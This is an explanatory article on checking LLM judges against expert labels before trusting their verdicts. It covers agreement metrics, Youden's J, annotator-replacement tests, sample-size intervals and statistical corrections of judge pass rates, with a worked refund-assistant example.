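# Checking an LLM Judge Against Ground Truth Before Trusting Its Rankings

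## What an LLM judge does and how its reliability is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models. A developer gives it a question, one or more answers and a prompt with the grading criteria. The judge returns a verdict, which can be pass or fail, a number on a scale, or a choice between the answers. The practice spread after 2023, when evaluation projects such as MT-Bench and G-Eval began to grade open-ended answers this way. Measuring how often a judge is right requires comparing its verdicts with ground truth, a set of reference verdicts such as expert labels, an answer key or the results of running tests.

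Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that judges work in two formats, which estimate different quantities. In pointwise judging, the judge grades each answer separately against an answer key or a rubric (a written list of criteria), and the share of answers it passes estimates the model's accuracy. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question, which yields a win rate. A model can win 90% of its comparisons against a worse model and still get most questions wrong.

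Each format has its own weakness. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that a judge scoring answers from 0 to 100 used only about 20 distinct values, so two answers to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time. Pairwise comparison broke most of those ties. But a forced choice can produce a winner where there is hardly a difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that two judges picked winners between answers even though the same judges' average scores for them differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale.

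Teams use LLM judges mainly because people are slow and expensive. For *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues needed an estimated 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five models wrote on 366 faulty student programs. A developer who wants to try each new model would have to repeat that work every few weeks. Judges have not replaced people, though. Of the 31 teams with deployed AI agents that answered the relevant survey question for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 52% reported using an LLM judge and 74% reported human review.

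People use the verdicts to make three kinds of decision. System ranking orders whole models or agents by their average quality over many tasks, as a leaderboard does. Within-prompt selection picks the best of several answers to one prompt. Promotion replaces the model, prompt or agent version in use with a new candidate. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a promotion gate for software used by fraud and money-laundering investigators. A new model or prompt goes live only after a panel of judges has scored its output, and the team first compares the judges with human labels.

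### A refund assistant and its challenger

Suppose a shop uses an assistant, A, to answer customers' questions about refunds, and has another assistant, B, ready to replace it. A pointwise judge passes 70% of A's answers and 74% of B's. Should the shop replace A with B?

B's pass rate may be four points higher because B gives better answers, because of chance in the sample, or because the judge's errors favor B. The pass rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody yet knows how often the judge is wrong about refunds.

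To check the judge, the shop builds a calibration set, a collection of items that each have both a judge verdict and a ground-truth label. Experts label 100 refund answers as good and 100 as bad. Without access to the labels, the judge passes 90 of the good answers and 30 of the bad ones.

| | Experts: good | Experts: bad | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 70 | 80 |
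| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, here 90/100 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it rejects, here 70/100 = 0.70. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two values for its main illustration. Youden's J, an index from 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, combines them as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here is 0.60. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers at the same rate, since its verdict then carries no information about quality.

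The agreement rate is simpler. Judge and experts give the same verdict on 90 + 70 of the 200 answers, or 80%.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The judge passes 60% of the answers and the experts call 50% of them good, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with those proportions would coincide on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of the items. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds that level, as a fraction of the most it could:

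kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Kappa and J coincide here because the set is half good and half bad. With any other mix they generally part.

### How the mix of good and bad answers moves the numbers

Most answers from a working assistant are good, so a calibration set drawn from real traffic might hold 180 good answers and 20 bad ones. The same judge, with the same error rates, passes 162 of the good answers and 6 of the bad ones. It now agrees with the experts on the 162 good answers it passes and the 14 bad ones it fails, or 88% of the set. Chance agreement also rises, to 77.2%, and kappa falls to about 0.47.

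| | Same judge, 100 good and 100 bad | Same judge, 180 good and 20 bad | Judge that passes everything, 180 good and 20 bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the last column, a judge that passes every answer without reading it would have 90% agreement, compared with 88% for the real judge.

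Real judges come fairly close to this. When Jain and colleagues had 14 language models check feedback on student programs, most recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so overall agreement could still be high. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would agree with the experts on about 91% of such items but have a J of 0.21.

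Kappa gives some protection against this, but it also needs care. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human verdicts on 2,391 pairwise comparisons from MT-Bench and found that an agreement rate of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the gap, can account for only part of it. If the three possible verdicts (one answer wins, the other wins, or a tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The paper's agreement rate leaves out the items that people called ties, while its kappa seems to include them, so the two figures probably describe different sets of items. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends that anyone who reports a single coefficient also state how they handled ties and abstentions and print the full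 table of verdicts against labels, from which readers can calculate every measure above.

### The case for choosing judges by J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta that appeared in the industry track of the EACL 2026 conference, argue that a team choosing between pointwise judges should pick the one with the highest J. Their argument starts from what a judge does to a pass rate. If a share x of a model's answers is truly good, the judge passes

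y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

of them. For the refund judge that is y = 0.30 + 0.60x, a straight line whose slope is J. A true gap of ten points between two models therefore shrinks to six in the judge's scores, and a judge with a J of 0.21 would shrink it to two. Reading the line backwards gives a formula for correcting the scores.

They add that J does not change with the mix of good and bad items, or if someone relabels "good" as the negative class. Kappa does change with the mix, and they also consider it the wrong kind of measure because it describes how consistently two raters label the same items, not how well a judge matches a known truth. For everyday reporting they prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. The refund judge has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on both calibration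 sets.

In one example from safety testing, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. A sensitive judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while a cautious judge caught 57% and cleared 92%. The cautious judge has the higher plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the sensitive judge has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). In a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy found the one that best ranked the models in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

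So J is the better guide, but it was still wrong in a quarter of the scenarios, partly because it measures how much of the gap between two models remains after judging but not the sampling error in that gap. In the safety case, the sensitive judge flags 19.6% of responses and the cautious one 11.6%, and at these levels the higher rate varies more from sample to sample. When each judge's J is divided by its sampling error, the two judges are almost equally good at telling apart two models with violation rates near 8%.

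Collot and colleagues acknowledge a larger underlying assumption, that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model it compares. In the refund example, if the error rates from the calibration set hold for both assistants, the four-point gap corresponds to a true gap of nearly seven points in B's favour. But suppose the assistants are equally good, with two thirds of each one's answers being good, and the judge passes 30% of A's bad answers and 42% of B's, perhaps because B phrases its mistakes more confidently. The judge would still report exactly 70% and 74%.

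### Consistency, confidence and bias

An LLM judge is consistent if it returns the same verdict when rerun on the same item. A consistent judge may still be wrong every time, so only labels can establish whether its verdicts are correct, meaning that they match ground truth.

An LLM judge does not always give the same verdict when it repeats a comparison. Yagubyan repeated pairwise comparisons 50 times each and found that on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. The study covered 29 questions with closely matched answers and two older OpenAI models. It also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the differences may be due to order rather than randomness.

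High consistency, however, is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. The most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself, yet it had the strongest bias toward one answer position of all 21 judges and a kappa of only 0.29 on JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the same pattern for two small models. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores tracked human ratings less well. LLaMA's correlation with human ratings also ranged from 0.59 on factual questions to 0.03 on mathematics, which is a good reason for the shop to build its calibration set from refund questions instead of borrowing a figure from a general benchmark. Averaging over reruns doesn't help when the error is systematic. In an audit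 of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that each judge was consistently too harsh or too lenient, so repetition only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

The word "calibration" is used in two senses. In the wide sense, which Lee and colleagues use when they write of a calibration dataset, it means checking a judge's verdicts against ground truth and acting on the errors. In the narrow sense, it means that a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the verdicts it holds with 80% confidence. Two common measures of calibration in the narrow sense are expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A judge can have perfectly calibrated confidence without being able to tell good answers from bad. On the set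 with 180 good answers, for example, a judge that declared every answer good with 90% confidence would be right 90% of the time but have a J of zero.

Three biases recur in studies of judges. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the order of the answers, and even a fairly strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Norman and colleagues found almost none in their 21 judges, but Yang and colleagues could sway MiniMax judges by padding answers with empty text. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants.

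Researchers disagree about how strong self-preference is. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced judges' own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers and concluded that uncertainty on hard questions accounts for an average of 89.6% of the effect in earlier experiments. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. If the refund judge and challenger B run on the same model, the shop has a specific reason to distrust the four points.

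### Four views on what to do with the measurement

On the first view, a team may use a judge once it agrees with people well enough. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) sets that level at a kappa within one standard deviation of the human average. On the second, the team keeps an imperfect judge and corrects its pass rates with a small labelled sample, as Lee and colleagues propose. On the third, the judge decides only the cases where the team can bound the judge's error rate, and the rest go to a stronger judge or a person. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* similarly send low-confidence verdicts to experts. On the fourth, the team uses no judge and chooses by tests, repeated runs and cost. A small experiment in *Local-First RSI* (2026) gives this approach some support. Its gate of fixed tests accepted none of 11 decoy changes, while a judge accepted eight.

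## First view: use a judge once it agrees with people well enough

The best argument for using a judge once it has passed an agreement test is that people who grade the same answers also disagree with each other, on some tasks in a third of cases or more. If a judge agrees with people as often as they agree among themselves, a team can use it in place of one more human grader without reducing agreement, and save most of the cost. Anyone who rejects such a judge because it is sometimes wrong would have to reject the human graders too.

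The case for this view goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the rates fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting. GPT-4 still did slightly better, but agreement between people was a fairly low standard to meet.

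Agreement also varied widely around the average. GPT-4 and the voters agreed on about 70% of comparisons between closely matched chatbots and on nearly 100% when one chatbot was far better. A team that compares its current assistant with a slightly changed version is usually comparing closely matched models, and even a judge with high average agreement can rank those wrongly. GPT-4 also judged poorly when it had to know the right answer. In 20 checks on maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. That fell to three times when it first solved the problem itself and then saw its own solution as a reference.

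### The alternative annotator test

Setting 85% beside 81% leaves two things open: how much of the gap is chance, and how far below the human figure a judge may fall. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper from the ACL conference, turned the comparison into a statistical test with a yes or no answer. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It needs no answer key, because the annotators' shared view stands in for ground truth. The steps are these:

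1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the judge, and the share who chose the same label as the annotator left out.
2. Give the judge a point on each item where its share is at least as high as the annotator's, and give the annotator a point where the reverse holds. Both get a point for a draw. The averages over all items are the two advantage probabilities, ρ(judge) and ρ(annotator).
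3. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ(judge) > ρ(annotator) − ε. The cost allowance ε is the amount by which the judge may trail, given that it is cheaper. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests, since each one is another chance of a lucky win. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at 5% or less, even when the tests depend on each other.
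5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators against whom the judge wins. The judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose three experts label 100 refund answers and the shop leaves out the first expert. The judge and the expert draw on 80 answers, the judge is closer to the other two experts on 8, and the expert is closer on 12. Then ρ(judge) is 0.88 and ρ(expert) is 0.92. The expert leads by 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.045. At an allowance of 0.2,

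t = (0.04 − 0.20) / 0.045 ≈ −3.6

and the p-value is about 0.0003, so the judge wins. At an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.09 and the judge does not win. If the results for the other two experts are similar, the judge passes at 0.2 and fails at 0.1, although the labels are the same and the judge matched the other experts slightly less often than their colleague did. A pass at 0.2 means that the judge is not much worse than one more expert.

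Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Two could not read images, so the researchers tested only the other four on the image tasks. The results with a plain prompt were as follows.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Cost allowance | Models that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
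| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compare two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes/no questions on climate articles | 4 trained | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Judge sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries on four aspects | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
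| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Guess the star rating of a review | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes in free text | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

With four worked examples in the prompt, two models also passed SummEval. That left MT-Bench, where the argument from human disagreement began, as the only failure. The test there used only 120 items with an average of about two annotators each, so leaving one annotator out left roughly one person to compare against. The failure may be due as much to the limited data as to the judges.

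Results also varied within a dataset. On the skin images, every model passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with shape. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise testing each domain separately and correcting for multiple comparisons across all the tests.

The test's verdict depends heavily on the allowance. Among four models that Calderon and colleagues examined more closely, nearly all passed everywhere above 0.3 and nearly all failed everywhere below 0.05. A team should therefore choose the allowance before it sees any results. The test can also reward a judge for following the most common label. In SummEval, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B was the only model that gave top scores about as often, and the only one that passed on that aspect, even though its scores across the whole dataset barely correlated with human ratings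 (0.12). Calderon and colleagues offer a reweighted version of the test for such lopsided data.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) revised the method in *AltRA-Test* to handle datasets in which different people label different items, which the older test could not. They repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the judge's label, and measure how much the agreement among the three changes. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of annotators. By default, a judge passes if substituting its label raises disagreement by less than 10%, with 95% confidence. For instance, if the human panels score 0.60, the panels that include the judge have to stay above 0.56.

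The test used 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, and 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs, or in 95 when each judge could use its best prompt. The second figure somewhat overstates their performance, since a judge with several prompts has several chances to pass. Stronger models have made passing more common, but it still can't be assumed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, but every model failed on ratings of persuasiveness and loneliness.

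One dataset of small photographs also had an answer key, so the test results could be checked against accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the test is unreliable when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. If the annotators share a mistake, a judge that repeats it will also do well on any test that compares it with them.

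### From an agreement test to a promotion gate

A judge that can replace an annotator may still favour one of two candidates. A promotion gate built on this view therefore adds some conditions to the agreement test:

- The judge must reach an agreement floor, such as 85%, on each task family for which it will decide promotions.
- The judge must run on a different model from the candidates.
- The judge must see every pair of answers in both orders.
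- The judge must report a tie when the two candidates are identical.

The second condition guards against self-preference, but using a different model as the judge does not remove every bias of this sort. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) studied search engines in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* and found that LLM judges significantly favoured rankings that LLMs had produced. This bias could distort a comparison between an LLM and an older system, whichever model is the judge.

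For the third condition, Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. This precaution was justified because, on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%.

According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends that teams rerun the judge on the same outputs, measure its agreement with experts using a chance-corrected statistic, and compare at least two different judge models.

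### What 50 or 200 labels can show about an 85% floor

A judge that agrees with the experts on 45 of 50 items has an agreement rate of 90%, but its true rate on that kind of task could be well below the floor. The Wilson interval gives the plausible range. For an observed rate p on n items, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Agreements | Observed rate | 95% interval | Against a floor of 85% |
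| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% | Undecided |
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 86.5% to 98.9% | Above |
| 179 of 200 | 89.5% | 84.5% to 93.0% | Undecided |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% | Barely above |

With 45 agreements in 50, the shop can rule out a judge that is right 75% of the time, but it can't distinguish an 80% judge from a 95% one. A judge needs at least 48 agreements in 50 to clear the floor, and one with a true rate of 90% would get that many only about one time in nine. With 200 labels, the same judge would clear the floor a little more than half the time.

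A team that ignores the interval and accepts any judge with an observed rate of 85% or more risks the opposite mistake. A judge with a true rate of 80% would pass about one time in five with 50 labels, and about one time in 25 with 200.

A floor on overall agreement also does little to ensure that the judge catches bad answers when these are rare. On the refund set with 180 good answers and 20 bad ones, the judge rejected 14 of the bad ones. The interval for its specificity runs from 48% to 85%, so the shop could hardly tell whether the judge catches half of the bad answers or most of them. A gate meant to protect customers from bad answers needs a separate floor for specificity and enough bad answers in the calibration set to test it.

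### Testing a judge on identical candidates

Zheng and colleagues noticed that their judges always called two identical answers a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) made this into a formal test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They call any preference between two identical answers "dark current", after the small signal that light sensors give off even in the dark.

Their clone gate requires a judge to show such a preference less than 5% of the time. Because a judge that always answers "tie" would pass that gate, they add a utility gate, which requires the judge to pick the better of two different answers at least 75% of the time, with ties counted as misses. For both gates, the 95% confidence bound must clear the threshold, not just the raw rate. For a single test, passing the clone gate takes at least 59 identical pairs if the judge shows no preference in any of them, or 93 if it shows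 a preference in one.

They applied both gates to 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark of better and worse answers. The judges were two open-weight Qwen models, each with a neutral and a strict prompt. Neither model preferred one of two identical answers, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such false preferences at 2.9%. Both models also passed the utility gate with the neutral prompt, with lower bounds of 78% and 83%, but missed it with the strict prompt, one narrowly at 74.5% and the other clearly at 54%. For the model that clearly missed it, the strict prompt raised the number of ties from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons.

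With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b failed for the opposite reason. It picked the better answer often enough, but it chose one of two identical answers as better in 2 of 102 cases (2%). The upper bound on that rate is 6%, so there was too little evidence to pass it.

The floor should apply to each task family, because a judge can pass overall and still do badly on one family. In a larger run on 485 further questions, a third Qwen model passed both gates with both prompts. With the strict prompt it chose correctly in 80% of all comparisons, but in only 58 of 154 (38%) on questions that test precise instruction-following. A shop whose assistant must follow exact refund rules would have learned little from the overall pass.

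### Two judges that teams checked before relying on them

*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce published AI research, needed a judge because each attempt must meet a long list of small requirements. In a check called JudgeEval, people graded partial reproductions of five papers, requirement by requirement, and five OpenAI models then graded the same work. *PaperBench* chose o3-mini as the most cost-effective judge, with an F1 score of 0.83 at $66 per paper. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, with recall, another name for sensitivity. The check rightly used human labels on the judge's actual task, but five papers are a small sample for a field as varied as AI research.

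The other case shows how a judge can do well on agreement and still be useless in practice. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had 21 LLM judges each look for one kind of failure in its products' output. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts reviewing the judges' flags. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right, a precision of 0.6%.

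The reason is the low base rate of real failures. The 21 judges returned about 52,000 verdicts on those cases, and even after later improvements the team confirmed only 43 real failures, or roughly one in 1,200 verdicts. The judges raised a false alarm on 7.6% of the verdicts, a specificity of about 92%, but that meant about 90 false alarms for every real failure. Unless many of the unflagged responses were bad, the judges were right about 92% of the time overall and would have passed a floor of 85%.

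The team set most of the judges to flag a response only if three to five repeated runs all fail it, picked the judge model separately for each kind of failure, and rewrote the grading criteria so that only clear and serious failures count. On the same test cases, the number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 were right, raising precision to 49%. To check that the judges still flagged severe failures, the team ran them on 570 invented ones, and the judges caught them all.

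The improvement is large enough to be convincing even though its exact size is uncertain. The team tuned the judges on the same cases it used to measure them, and it checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. A more serious gap is that the severe cases excluded borderline failures by design. If a judge fails a borderline response on 80% of its runs, and the runs are independent, five runs will all fail it only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept missing some of these failures because their flags only guide later product changes, and they say the rule would not suit a live filter. They also report that a vendor's upgrade of one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, so a passed check applies only to the model version tested.

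### How far a failing judge can be improved

A team whose judge falls below the floor can try to improve it. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tests cheap ways to do this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. The judge scored four answers to each question from 1 to 10, and was right only if it scored the best answer higher than the other three.

| GPT-5.4 as judge | Accuracy | Cost |
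| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompt, one score per answer | 71.7% | 1.0× |
| One added sentence on what matters for the task | 74.7% | 1.1× |
| Average of eight scores per answer | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| Added sentence and eight scores | 83.6% | 5.3× |

Ties counted as errors, and most of this gain came from breaking them. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 3.2%. If those figures cover every question with a tied top score, GPT-5.4 picked a wrong answer outright on 7.9% of questions at the start and 13.2% at the end. A team that keeps its current model whenever the judge reports a tie would make more correct promotions with these changes, but probably more wrong ones too.

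Averaging also did little for the judge's weakest subject, precise instruction-following, where the Qwen judge had trouble as well. GPT-5.4 rose from 34% to only 49% on it. Changing the model helped more. With the same two techniques, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, reached 68% on that subject and 85.8% overall, at 1.3 times the original cost. The overall result was the best in the study, but its 95% interval runs from about 84% to 87.5%, so even this judge has not clearly passed a floor of 85%.

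## Second view: correct the judge's scores with a small labelled sample

An imperfect judge can still give accurate averages if a team measures its errors and corrects for them. People who hold this view compare the judge to a medical test that misses some infections and raises some false alarms. Epidemiologists use such a test's error rates to estimate how many people in a population are infected, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic. The refund judge rejects only 70% of bad answers and would fail most agreement floors, but on this view a team can still use it to estimate how many of an assistant's answers are good.

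The correction works only on averages and doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong. It can therefore help a team rank systems or decide whether to promote one, but not pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

### Correcting a pass rate

The correction reverses the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate. By the law of total probability, that rate combines the good answers the judge recognises with the bad ones it lets through:

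observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. The denominator is Youden's J, so the formula is undefined when J is zero.

The refund judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Assistant A's 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 66.7%, and assistant B's 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 73.3%. Both raw scores were too high, A's by more than B's. The next table shows why.

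| True share of good answers | Bad answers passed | Good answers rejected | Raw score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 18% | 4% | 54% |
| 66.7% (A) | 10% | 6.7% | 70% |
| 73.3% (B) | 8% | 7.3% | 74% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 3% | 9% | 84% |

The judge's errors inflate a weak assistant's score, because many of its answers are bad and the judge passes some of them by mistake, and lower a strong assistant's score, because the judge rejects some of its many good answers. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), here 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%, and pull all other scores towards that point.

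The correction widens B's lead from 4 points to 6.7, but it can't change the order when both assistants share the same error rates, because it applies the same increasing function to both scores. The order can change only if the shop measures the error rates separately for each assistant. In the earlier case where the judge passes 42% of B's bad answers, B's corrected score is (0.74 − 0.42) / 0.48 = 66.7%, the same as A's. A team that applies error rates measured on one model to another can therefore pick a false winner.

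### How precise the corrected score is

A corrected score is uncertain because the judge graded a limited number of answers and because the experts labelled a limited number. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + x² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, x is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. A 95% interval is roughly x ± 1.96 times the square root of the variance. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each measured error rate, and about two of each to the counts behind the pass rate. They also shift the interval's centre slightly.

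Suppose the judge graded 1,000 answers from each assistant, to different questions. With the 200 calibration labels, the interval for A runs from 57.4% to 76.9% and the interval for B from 64.4% to 83.8%.

The heavy overlap between the two intervals overstates the uncertainty in the comparison, because both estimates use the same calibration set and an error in the measured specificity moves them in the same direction. The difference between them is 6.7 points, which is the raw difference of 4 points divided by J. Its interval runs from about 0 to 13 points, compared with about 0 to 8 for the raw difference. The correction increased the difference and its uncertainty by the same factor, so the shop now has a better estimate of how far ahead B is, but no stronger evidence that B is ahead.

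The correction divides by J, which is also why a weak judge gives such wide intervals. At a J of 0.2, it multiplies every error by five. The margins below are for an assistant with a true rate of two thirds, using 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind.

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 each | 0.8 | ±6.6 points |
| 0.8 each | 0.6 | ±11.0 points |
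| 0.7 each | 0.4 | ±18.4 points |
| 0.6 each | 0.2 | ±39.0 points |

If experts labelled 200 random answers from this assistant and ignored the judge, their estimate would have a margin of error of ±6.5 points, so correcting the judge's scores doesn't always save work.

A team can shorten the interval somewhat by choosing how many good and bad answers to label. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for example, ten answers of each kind, which gives rough error rates. They then divide the remaining labels so that

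m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For assistant A, the ratio of bad to good answers is 0.43 × 1.73 = 0.74, or 85 bad answers and 115 good ones out of 200. The interval is then less than 1% shorter than with an even split. The gain is larger for weak assistants. If the judge passed only 35% of an assistant's answers, most of those passes would be mistakes, so the specificity would matter most. The formula would then give 153 bad answers and 47 good ones, and the interval would be about 16% shorter than with an even split.

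In practice the split is hard to arrange, because nobody knows whether an answer is good until an expert has labelled it. A team with few bad answers has to label many good ones to find enough bad ones. Looking only among the answers the judge failed would inflate the specificity, because every bad answer found there would count as a correct rejection.

Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with these error rates, 1,000 judged items and 200 labels. For most true accuracies, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They then estimated the win rates of six older chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and 10% of the human votes served as calibration labels. Over 100 random splits, the correction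 brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points in width, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

The same idea extends to grades with more than two levels. Instead of sensitivity and specificity, the correction uses a table of how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade. Inverting that table corrects the whole distribution of grades. In a simulation with 1,000 papers on a six-level review scale, a judge that avoided extreme grades gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average, although only 250 deserved it. The correction reduced that figure to 265. With more levels, there are more error rates to estimate, and rare grades may have too few labels.

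### Prediction-powered inference

A team can also skip sensitivity and specificity and measure the judge's average error directly. The true rate equals the judge's pass rate minus the amount by which that pass rate is too high. The judge's verdicts on many unlabelled answers give the first number, and a random labelled sample gives the second:

estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled answers − average of (verdict − label) on the labelled answers

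This method is called prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Suppose experts label 150 random answers from A and find 100 good and 50 bad. The judge passes 90 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones, or 105 in total. Its pass rate on the sample is 70% and the true rate is 66.7%, so it overestimates the rate by 3.3 points. If it also passes 70% of A's 1,000 unlabelled answers, the corrected estimate is 70 − 3.3 = 66.7%.

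The judge's bias appears in both terms and cancels out, so the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers the team wants to evaluate. The formula also works for numerical scores if the judge and the experts use the same scale.

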